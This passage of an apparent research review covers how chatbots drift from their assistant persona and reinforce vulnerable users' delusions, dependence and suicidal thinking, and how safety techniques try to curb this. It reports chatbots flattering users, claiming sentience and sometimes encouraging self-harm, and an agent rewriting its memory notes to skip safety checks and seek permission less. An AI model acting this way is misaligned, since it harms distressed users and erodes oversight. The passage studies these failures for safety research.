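3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one list of numbers, or vector, for each role, and did the same for the model answering as itself.
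4. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the model's own vector. The result is the Assistant Axis.

To place a reply on the axis, Lu and colleagues multiply its average activations by the matching numbers in the axis and add the products. A high total means the model is close to its usual assistant character. As a check, they analysed the role vectors alone and found that the main difference among them ran in a similar direction to the axis. Evaluators and consultants were near one end, and ghosts and bards were near the other.

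They then measured persona drift, the movement away from that assistant character during a conversation. Simulated users held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. The models stayed in the assistant range in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever of three other models played the user.

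Emotional disclosures, such as a user's account of a pottery class where their hands shook badly, were among the messages that shifted the models' behaviour most. A vulnerable user can therefore cause drift just by explaining what is wrong.

A model can drift without doing harm, so Lu and colleagues used a separate two-turn test to see whether drift goes with harmful replies. In the first turn the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question, and in the second it received a harmful request. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Squared, those figures mean that position accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. Much also depends on the character, since *angel* and *demon* lie about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful replies.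 The test assigned roles to the model, so the correlation can't be used to predict how a model will behave late in a long conversation, such as one about grief.

### Whether drift has momentum

A model that has begun to drift might continue because of its current position, or it might only be responding to the latest user message. To test this, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the position of the model's next reply. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

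The first result limits how much momentum the model could have. A model with no momentum could produce the second result, so it need not reflect anything more complicated. Suppose the latest message accounts for 65% of the variation in position, the rest is random, and one message's effect has a correlation of 0.5 with the next one's because people tend to stay on a subject. The latest message would then explain about 12% of the variation in the change, close to what Lu and colleagues found.

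Neither figure rules out momentum. As Lu and colleagues note, the user's message itself depends on the conversation so far, so a prediction from the message alone attributes to it any effects that came from earlier replies. If a grand reply leads the user to write a grander message, which draws a still grander reply, the conversation has momentum even if the model is responding only to the latest message.

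A change of subject can return a model to its usual assistant behaviour. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, Qwen played a corrupt information broker and complied with harmful requests in every rerun. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its position returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. Tang and colleagues likewise found that a weakened position on one turn did not reliably predict a later collapse. Operators therefore have some reason to intervene even late in a conversation, especially since a user absorbed in a crisis or a delusion may not change the subject on their own.

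### Whether drift levels off

Drift should level off if each reply depends mainly on recent messages, and Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) report in *Drift No More?* that it does. At each turn, they compared a test model's probabilities for the next words with those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1, that had read the same conversation. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as the difference between them grows. In one task, the models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly chatty style. In another, the models played customers in simulated airline and retail conversations.

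Writing *D*ₜ for the divergence at turn *t*, Dongre and colleagues fitted the line

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ

When *b* is negative, a high divergence tends to fall, and divergence stops changing on average at −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B in the rewriting task, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, so this level was about 20.4. Reminding the model of its original instructions lowered that level to 17.6.

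The negative *b* is weak evidence for the restoring force that Dongre and colleagues infer from it. If the divergence were random noise around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and *b* would be near −1. Three of their six estimates are within 0.05 of −1. Reminders were also less dependable than the paper's summary suggests. With them, the estimated level for Llama 3.1 70B in the rewriting task rose from 14.8 to 15.7. In the customer conversations, reminders reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%.

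The experiments showed no runaway growth over eight to ten turns, but they used mostly small models and low-stakes tasks. Brooks's conversation was hundreds of times longer. A stable level is also not necessarily safe. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen drifted far from the assistant end and stayed there while it encouraged a user's delusion.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the drift by correcting the activations while the model computes its reply. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis:

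*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the activation at one layer, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of *h* along it. The threshold, *τ*, is the lowest position allowed. If *τ* is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2*v* to raise the position to 5, but a position of 6 is unchanged. An ordinary reply from the assistant character therefore needs little or no correction.

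Lu and colleagues set *τ* close to the assistant's typical position and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose these settings from many based on results from the same tests, so the true reduction may be somewhat smaller. The figure also comes from 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, which is very different from a long conversation with a distressed person.

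The evidence for long conversations consists of a few case studies. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied that the user was "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With the cap, it hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. With the cap, it recognised the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress.

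Lu and colleagues produced the capped versions by replaying the same user messages, which the simulated user had written in response to the original replies. The comparison shows that the cap improved the replies, but not whether the user would then have calmed down, argued or left, so it reveals little about how the conversation would have gone. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies were the best way to respond to someone at risk.

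The cap also corrects movement in only one direction. A model might flatter a user while staying entirely in character as a helpful assistant, and limiting its distance from that character would not prevent this. It is still unclear whether the collapses that Tang and colleagues recorded involve movement along the axis. Nobody outside the developer can check this for a closed commercial model, because measuring it requires access to the activations.

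### Memory that outlasts the conversation

Capping changes the current reply but not stored memories. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how ordinary use changes these memories in OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that can operate software and keeps files of notes about its user and its own working habits. They generated 24-turn conversations about everyday tasks, in which nobody tried to manipulate the agent. They then scored edits to the files that would make the agent ask permission less often, use its tools more freely or skip safety checks.

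All four models that Xu and colleagues tested made such edits. The average score for ordinary conversations ranged from 3.9 for Grok 4.20 to 6.7 for MiniMax M2.7. For comparison, they also added a single malicious instruction to each conversation, in four different forms. In every model, at least one of these forms scored lower than the ordinary conversations. The altered versions contained the same everyday exchanges, so those exchanges apparently caused most of the damage. Conversations based on real users' messages also produced risky edits.

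The underlying error is treating a one-time request as a standing rule. It could also harm a vulnerable user, although Xu and colleagues did not test for that. Suppose someone tells a chatbot on a bad evening to stop suggesting a therapist, and it stores the note "does not want therapy suggestions". In every later conversation, that note would make the chatbot less likely to suggest a therapist, which is one of the most useful protective replies.

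Xu and colleagues' remedy, StateGuard, has a separate model review each change to the files after a conversation and undo the risky ones. It brought the scores close to zero but also undid many harmless changes, which they accept for the sake of safety. In a companion or health chatbot, this could be a considerable drawback, because the discarded notes might include the user's diagnosis or the name of the friend they had agreed to call.

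## How a chatbot and a vulnerable user reinforce each other

A man tells a chatbot that his colleagues went to lunch without him, and asks whether they meant to leave him out. The chatbot says it does sound deliberate. He thinks it over, remembers other slights, and returns to describe them, now with less doubt. The context now contains both his new message and the chatbot's earlier agreement, so the chatbot will probably agree more firmly in its next reply.

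Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this mutual reinforcement bidirectional belief amplification. A *folie à deux* is a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. The paper argues that the danger comes from how human and chatbot tendencies combine. People tend to favour information that fits what they already think, and to reason towards comforting conclusions. Chatbots tend to agree, and they adapt to what the user reveals in the conversation. They also write with the same confidence whether or not they are right, and between people confidence is usually a sign of knowledge. The user therefore mistakes the chatbot's restatement of his own idea for an informed, independent opinion.

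Dohnány and colleagues suggest that anyone could be drawn into this mutual reinforcement, but some people more easily than others. People with psychosis often reach firm conclusions on little evidence. Someone with social anxiety may prefer talking to a chatbot because it can't reject them, and so have fewer chances to check their ideas with other people. The research team includes psychiatrists who have seen similar patterns in UK clinics, but they describe much of their proposal as speculative.

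The paper's own test used the lunch example. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a set degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot in one of six characters, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Over 300 conversations of ten turns, each side's paranoia predicted the other's in the next message, with a coefficient of 0.37 for the chatbot's effect on the user and 0.45 for the reverse. Because GPT-4o-mini played both sides, this mostly shows that the model matches the tone of its input.

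The rival explanation is that these users would have become deluded anyway. Patients have been working new technology into their delusions for at least a century. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 1919 account of an "influencing machine", which patients with schizophrenia believed was wired to their beds. Radio and television later appeared in delusions too, without necessarily causing the illness. Unlike a radio, though, a chatbot responds to what the user says, and the dispute is about whether its responses change the course of the illness.

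### Delusion, dependence and suicidal thinking

Each time a chatbot affirms a delusion, the user becomes more convinced and has more to think about. Mehta and colleagues point out that odd beliefs are fairly common and become a clinical problem mainly through conviction, preoccupation and distress. A chatbot could therefore make someone worse without giving them any new ideas. Mehta and colleagues also cite clinical work suggesting that contradicting a delusion often fails. When a user's conviction is settled, a protective reply might take their fear seriously without confirming its supposed cause, and involve someone who knows them. Brooks, who kept asking whether he was deluded, was more open to a plain answer than a user with a settled conviction would be.

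A user can become dependent on a chatbot even if it never says anything false. A lonely person feels better after talking to the chatbot, which never tires of them and needs nothing back. Friends begin to seem like hard work, so the person sees less of them and has more lonely evenings to fill. Zhu and colleagues summarise a post by a Reddit user who had depended on AI for about a year while isolated and under strain. The user wanted to stop only after a distressing reply left them full of guilt and shame. A more protective reply would stay warm, avoid suggesting that the chatbot has feelings for the user, and take an interest in the people they might call. It needs to come before the user has lost touch with those people.

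When someone is suicidal, sympathy itself can drive the loop. The user explains why life is unbearable, and the chatbot says that it understands. The user is relieved and goes into more detail, and after a few hours the context consists largely of reasons to die. Moore and colleagues note from clinical research that talking about suicidal thoughts can help, so refusing to discuss them is not a solution, but they warn that indulging the fantasy may do harm. A protective reply therefore acknowledges the pain without agreeing that the user should die, and tries to bring in another person at once. This is more urgent than with dependence because the user may die before the chatbot can correct a clumsy reply.

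A reply that suits one loop can worsen another. The close attention that suits a suicidal user may deepen dependence. Someone with paranoia may hear "I can see why you feel that way" as confirmation that they are being followed. One person can also be in all three loops. A user in Moore and colleagues' study believed that AI was sentient, declared love for the chatbot, and died by suicide.

### A user who reasons perfectly

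Weak reasoning may make a spiral more likely, but it isn't necessary. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a user who follows Bayes' rule exactly. She wants to settle a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

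1. The user states an opinion. The more strongly she believes an answer, the more often she states it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true answer and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random and tells the truth. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
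4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

A fact is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the answer it supports is true (60% against 40%), so each reply shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5 towards one answer or the other. Once she has heard 12 more replies for the false answer than for the true one, her odds on the false answer are about 130 to 1. She is then more than 99% confident in it, which Chandra and colleagues count as a "catastrophic" spiral. With an impartial chatbot this happens less than 1% of the time, because most replies favour the truth.

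Now let *π* be the share of replies that are sycophantic and *q* the user's current belief in the false answer. The probability that the next reply supports the false answer is

*πq* + 0.4(1 − *π*)

The first term creates the loop, because a stronger false belief makes a false confirmation more likely. If *π* is 0.8, the whole expression exceeds one half once *q* passes 52.5%, and replies are then more likely to push the user further into error than to pull her out. A single misleading reply at the start is enough to cross that threshold, since it takes her from 50% to 60%. Because the chatbot's only bias is towards agreement, the same mechanism can also carry her quickly to the truth if chance tips her that way first.

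Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. The rate of catastrophic spirals rose with sycophancy, reaching 50% for a chatbot that was always sycophantic. A chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every level, so agreeing with the user did harm beyond that of the false claims.

Banning the chatbot from stating falsehoods helped, but a user who sees only true statements can still become certain of something untrue. If the chatbot has two facts to choose from, it can find at least one that supports the false answer 64% of the time, even though only 40% of facts support that answer.

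Chandra and colleagues then warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but not how often, and she estimated this as the conversation went on. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Beyond 60% the rate fell again, because the sycophancy became easy to spot. A warned user did worse with a sycophantic chatbot that stated only true facts than with one that made facts up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

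The warned user's risk is necessarily small in absolute terms. If she starts undecided and correctly understands how the chatbot works, she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. This limit follows from the rules of probability, whatever the simulation's settings. The 50% figure applies to a user who calculates probabilities perfectly but wrongly assumes that a sycophantic chatbot is impartial.

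Real users fall somewhere between the two. Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him but kept talking to it. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy grew sceptical and others welcomed it. The ideal reasoner in their model learns about the question only from the chatbot and takes every reply into account. A stubborn person who ignores the chatbot, or asks a friend, would do better, so they go too far in treating the ideal reasoner as the most resistant user possible. The model also covers only beliefs, not loneliness or despair.

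### Nineteen people's chat logs

Moore and colleagues examined how such conversations went in practice, using logs of 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users who had reported psychological harm. They found many of these users through a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. They left out logs with no evidence of delusion. The study doesn't show how common such conversations are, because every case was chosen after it had gone wrong.

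Moore and colleagues defined 28 codes, such as a user expressing isolation or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to apply the codes to every message, with the three preceding messages as context. On a sample of 560 items, its labels matched the majority judgement of human raters 78% of the time. By this count, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. More than 70% of chatbot messages were coded as sycophantic, but that category includes summarising what the user has just said, as a good listener would, so the figure probably overstates the flattery.

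Some of the patterns are consistent with a feedback loop between user and chatbot. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. After a romantic message from either side, conversations went on for more than twice as long as they otherwise did. The chatbot's declarations may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have written more romantic messages and stayed longer regardless of what the chatbot replied.

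One user kept this mutual reinforcement going across chats by asking the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, pasting the message into new conversations and repeatedly refining it. The chatbot wrote that this had caused "emergent behavior".

Moore and colleagues checked by hand the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases, and discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts about other people, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, so these rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. Still, the failures happened in real crises as well as in tests.

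### Who influences whom

Counting messages can't show whether the chatbot leads the user or follows. Mehta and colleagues tried to separate the two with what appear to be the same 19 people's logs, so theirs is a second analysis of the same cases and not an independent sample. For each message from a user, their model is

log-odds of a delusional message = *α* + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂

Here *α* is the person's baseline, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the running totals, described earlier, of the chatbot's and the user's delusional messages, respectively. Both totals decay with each of the user's turns. The *β* values give the strength of each influence. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages. Adding one to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

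| Influence | Strength (*β*) | Half-life, in turns | Average influence over the logs, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user affected the chatbot strongly but briefly. The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. In about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, this influence raised the odds of a further delusional message at least sevenfold. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that the user sets spinning. If they are right, making a chatbot less agreeable to the user's latest message would not fix the main problem, because the chatbot would still build on what it had already said.

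The evidence that chatbots influence users is thinner than the evidence that users influence chatbots. Mehta and colleagues found that their statistical model fitted significantly worse without the chatbot's influence on the user. But including it improved the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by about 1%, and with 390,000 messages a small improvement is enough to be statistically significant. They describe the chatbot's influence as longer-lasting than the user's, but it still halves in less than one turn.

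The method tests whether one side's messages help predict the other's, beyond what the other side's own history predicts. If one side influenced the other, that pattern would appear, but it would also appear if a manic episode made the user write delusional messages for a week and the chatbot sent delusional replies throughout. The labelling could also produce the pattern. The annotating model was given each message along with the three before it, so one delusional message could have affected how it labelled the next three. The result would look like short-lived influence, lasting roughly as long as the influence Mehta and colleagues found. They also modelled only the chatbot's endorsements, so their results can't show whether challenging users' delusions would have slowed the escalation.

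An experiment could settle the matter, but nobody can ethically assign people to a chatbot that encourages their delusions.

### DelusionScore

Simulated users let researchers run experiments that would be unethical with vulnerable people, but these experiments don't show how real people respond. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) started with 1,166 Reddit users, each of whom had posted at least 100 times in communities about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices. The comparison group had similar writing habits but posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering, and never in the mental health communities. A small language model, GPT-5-nano, read five of a person's posts and then imitated that person through 34 turns with GPT-5 or one of two small open models.

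DelusionScore is a number from 0 to 1, produced by a classifier trained to distinguish the first kind of post from the second. In conversations with GPT-5, it rose by an average of 0.021 a turn for simulated users from the first group and fell by 0.013 a turn for the others. The two open models gave similar results. The score rose fastest when the simulated user questioned whether the world was real. GPT-5 sometimes responded by mentioning that philosophers have proposed simulation theories, which is accurate but not very helpful to a user with those doubts.

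The score measures resemblance to a set of Reddit communities, some of which are about feeling detached from oneself or daydreaming excessively, and neither of these is a delusion. A simulated user who dwelt on how unreal everything felt could raise the score without believing anything false. With GPT-5, the score rose by 0.021 a turn overall, but by at most 0.013 in any of the 11 themes that Shimgekar and colleagues analysed separately. This is hard to explain unless the conversations moved towards higher-scoring themes as they went on.

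A second comparison gives better evidence about cause. Shimgekar and colleagues repeated the conversations with one change, giving the chatbot the score of the user's latest message at every turn. GPT-5 became more cautious, and the score fell by 0.019 a turn instead of rising. The simulated users were of the same kind as before, so the difference must have started with the chatbot's replies. At least in simulation, then, a chatbot can reverse the loop. Zhu and colleagues cite other work with simulated users that describes "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops" for a wider range of conditions. But a simulated user has no illness that could persist after the conversation improves, and a frightened person might not calm down so readily.

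### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to either a free choice of subject or a daily prompt on a personal or an impersonal topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

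The clearest causal result is that a more expressive chatbot kept people talking for longer. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those with text. The study assigned the versions at random, so the design must have caused the difference.

People who talked to the chatbot for longer also ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, socialised less and showed more problematic use, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for where each person started. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum, so the randomisation can't show whether longer use caused these outcomes. A bad month, for example, might lead someone both to talk to the chatbot more and to feel lonelier. Research on internet use suggests that loneliness and compulsive use each lead to the other. Heavy use isn't always a bad sign, though.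 In one gaming study that Fang and colleagues mention, deeply involved players fared better than lonely people who played casually.

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues also report that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. That comparison is less reliable than it sounds, because the voice itself made people talk for longer. Six minutes a day is typical for someone using the engaging voice, but a text user who spends that long is keener than most. Matching users on time therefore compares different kinds of people and loses part of the benefit of random assignment.

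The trial also differed greatly from the cases that prompted it. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, while Brooks was spending more than ten hours a day. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so few participants can have been very attached. A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, surveyed more than 4,000 users and analysed over 3 million conversations. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. Averaging results across about a thousand mostly light users could easily hide harm to such a small group.

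### Help for lonely and distressed people

The same features that sustain a harmful loop can also help people. A chatbot is available at three in the morning, doesn't judge, and costs little or nothing, while a therapist may have a waiting list of months. Dohnány and colleagues mention reports of greater happiness and fewer suicidal thoughts among chatbot users, and Fang and colleagues cite studies in which even short-term use reduced loneliness. In the survey described earlier, a few users also credited a chatbot with preventing a suicide attempt.

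The strongest evidence is a randomised trial, cited by Moore and colleagues, of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. Adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had significantly fewer symptoms after using it than people still on a waiting list. Because the trial randomly assigned participants, it is better evidence of benefit than the chat logs are of harm. But it compared Therabot with no treatment, so it can't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. It also doesn't show that a general-purpose chatbot would have the same effect.

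Studies that rate individual replies are less informative about these loops. In one that Moore and colleagues mention, people struggled to tell chatbots' responses from therapists' and rated the chatbots' as more empathetic. But users in all three loops already get empathetic replies, and the ratings can't distinguish a reply that helps someone through a bad night from one that brings them back every night for a year.

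Users' own reports have a similar limitation. People who say a chatbot saved them are as self-selected as people who join a support group because a chatbot harmed them. Someone at an early stage of dependence may also sincerely report feeling better. It helps to ask about the rest of the person's life too. Fang and colleagues did, and on average their participants finished the four weeks slightly less lonely but also spending slightly less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both changes.

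## Safe text-generation techniques and what they leave out

The replies that sustain a delusion or a dependence are mostly kind and attentive, and few would look wrong on their own. Developers designed most safety techniques to prevent replies that are harmful in themselves, such as encouragement to attempt suicide. These techniques are reply-level safeguards, meaning that each one assesses or guarantees the safety of a single reply. Some process the whole conversation first, but they don't account for how the reply will affect the user afterwards.

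### Training to refuse or to answer safely

Developers long trained chatbots to answer acceptable requests in full and refuse unacceptable ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, shows how brittle the result can be. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics but refused the same question when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

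OpenAI's replacement, safe-completion training, judges the reply instead of the request. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to choose between answering directly, giving general guidance that stays within the safety rules, and declining with a reason and some alternatives. In the second stage, the model writes replies and two grading models score them from 0 to 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*). The reward, the combined score that training then tries to raise, is

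*r* = *h* × *s*

A reply that clearly violates the rules has a safety score *s* of 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because it doesn't help the user. A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by supporting the user's well-being and goals in some other way. Doing either well gives it a high helpfulness score *h*.

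The reward encourages safe replies but doesn't guarantee them. Because it is the product of a safety score, *s*, and a helpfulness score, *h*, a less safe reply can get a higher reward if it is more helpful. For example, a borderline reply with an *s* of 0.8 and an *h* of 1 gets 0.8, while a perfectly safe reply with an *h* of 0.7 gets 0.7.

On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and 10 when it was malicious. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in whether they were trained for safe completion or refusal. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal version. When they compared pairs of replies, they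 found the safe-completion version's more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal version's in 30%.

The prompts concerned wrongdoing, sexual content, hate and private information, so the results reveal little about lonely or deluded users. The reward could also go wrong with them. ChatGPT offered Brooks a simpler version of his story for his brother, and he accepted. No rule about wrongdoing or hate would have forbidden writing it, so *s* would have been 1, and *h* would have been high since he wanted it. Because either kind of helpfulness is enough, the damage to his well-being need not have lowered the score. A reply telling Brooks that his brother had a point could at best have earned the same score.

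A safety rule against reinforcing delusions could lower *s* for replies that do so. OpenAI has since added related tests for emotional reliance and mental health, described in an addendum to its report on GPT-5, in which language models check whether a reply breaks the company's policies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains in difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, where the danger is typically clear only from the whole conversation. OpenAI also trains Astra not to present itself as a substitute for real-world relationships when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18.

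According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. That feature is aimed at misuse, but it shows that a model can apply different standards to different people.

Current safe completion uses much more than the latest message, but its main measure is still the share of replies and actions that OpenAI's policies allow. That measure depends on a grader being able to judge a reply when the model writes it. A reply that is acceptable tonight but leaves the user a little more isolated next month counts as a success.

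*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's decision about what to refuse, but adjusts its activations as it writes so that the refusal includes an explanation and something constructive. For a distressed user, this could soften the abrupt refusals described earlier.

### Classifiers that score one message

A classifier can catch safety problems that a model's training misses. At its simplest, it scores one message or reply at a time, and the operator acts on any score above a chosen threshold. OpenAI uses content filtering as one of the layers of protection around GPT-5, and tests its models without these layers to see how they behave on their own.

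The simplest classifiers look for keywords. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a paraphrase can get past them. A filter that looks for the word "suicide" would miss "I won't be around at Christmas". A language model can recognise that kind of message, but the operator has to run it alongside the chatbot. A newer type of classifier avoids most of the extra computation by using the activations that the chatbot already computes.

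A classifier has an error rate, measured on test messages, rather than a guarantee of safety. Even a low error rate can cause many false alarms when dangerous replies are rare. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million replies, it would flag 95 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. An operator who blocked them all would block about a hundred harmless replies for each dangerous one. Operators usually raise the threshold for flagging a reply, but the classifier then also ignores weak warning signs, which may be the only ones until late in a long conversation.

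The method assumes that a message means much the same whoever sends it and whatever came before. "Thank you for everything" could end a homework session or a night of suicidal messages, and a classifier that reads only that message has to give both the same score. It also can't add up repeated warning signs, as the earlier example of the dependent user showed. Moderators that read the whole transcript avoid this particular mistake.

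### A safety budget for each reply

A safeguard can also restrict what the model writes in the first place. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats writing a reply as a constrained Markov decision process, a series of choices with a limit on their total cost. The state is the prompt and the reply so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). One function scores how well the finished reply does its task. Another, the safety cost model, assigns a cost to unsafe content as it appears, and the reply's total cost must stay within a budget, *d*.

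Many constrained processes limit only the average cost. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) includes the dialogue history in the state and learns the costs from examples of good and bad behaviour, but it limits only the expected total. An average limit of 10 would allow one reply in ten to cost 100 if the other nine cost nothing. Ji and colleagues want every reply to stay within the budget "almost surely", which means with probability one.

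To do this, they add a tracker, *z*, to the state. It starts at *d* and changes with each token:

*z*ₜ₊₁ = (*z*ₜ − *c*ₜ) / *γ*

Here *c*ₜ is the safety cost of the latest token, which is never negative, and *γ* is a discount factor that makes later costs count for less when it is below 1. If *γ* is 1, the tracker subtracts each cost from the remaining budget. With a budget of 10, text with a safety cost of 4 leaves 6, so a continuation with a safety cost of 7 would break the limit. Ji and colleagues set the task cost to infinity whenever *z* falls to zero or below.

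Their safety theorem concerns the optimal policy, or rule for choosing tokens, in this new problem. If such a policy exists and its expected cost is finite, it keeps the reply within the budget with probability one, because any positive probability of exceeding the budget would make the expected cost infinite. It is also the best of the policies that meet this guarantee.

The theorem depends on the cost model. If the model assigns a cost above *d* to every possible answer to a prompt, no policy has a finite cost and the theorem doesn't apply. "Safe" means only that the total cost stays within the budget, so a reply telling a man that he has "pierced the veil" meets the guarantee if the cost model assigns it no cost.

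No program can examine every possible reply, so Ji and colleagues built an approximate version called InferenceGuard. It writes several continuations at a time, heavily penalizes those predicted to exceed the budget, and continues from the best of the rest. On a standard set of safety prompts, it kept 91.04% of replies within budget for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% for the safety-trained Beaver-7B. The theorem concerns an ideal policy, so the failures with Alpaca don't contradict it. The same cost model defined the budget and scored the results, so these figures are not an independent test of whether the replies were safe.

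InferenceGuard resets the tracker to *d* for every prompt. Its mathematical model also treats each step as completely predictable, because adding a token to a text has only one result. This model ends when the reply is finished, so it leaves out the person's response, which is much less predictable.

### BarrierSteer

BarrierSteer, a method from Tran and colleagues, corrects the model's activations while the model writes. Like the activation capping described earlier, it keeps activations on one side of a boundary, but it learns the boundary from examples of safe and unsafe replies. Engineers often call activations "hidden states", but anyone who runs the model can read them, and they are different from the user's hidden state.

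The method has three steps:

1. Tran and colleagues collect replies that people or automated classifiers have labelled safe or unsafe, and record the activations at every token. Each token gets the label of the whole reply, so even the harmless opening words of a dangerous reply count as unsafe.
2. They train a small neural network, the barrier function *b*, to give zero or more for the safe activations and a negative number for the unsafe ones.
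3. While the model writes a reply, the program checks the activations at each token and, if necessary, makes the smallest change that satisfies a safety condition.

With a single barrier, that condition is

∇*b*(*h*) · *u* + *α* *b*(*h*) ≥ 0

Here *h* is the current activation, *u* is the change since the previous token, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. The first term is the rate of change of *b*. The activations may move towards the boundary when *b* is positive, but only slowly once they are near it, and they have to move back when *b* is negative. If the model's next step already satisfies the condition, the program does not change it.

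Tran and colleagues prove their guarantee only locally. Over a small step and to a first approximation, activations in the safe region stay there and activations outside it return at an exponential rate. That rate can be slow, because at the *α* of 0.01 used for the main results, the condition requires activations to recover only 1% of the shortfall per token. In the idealised process, halving the shortfall could therefore take about 69 tokens, or some fifty English words, and a reply can do harm before then.

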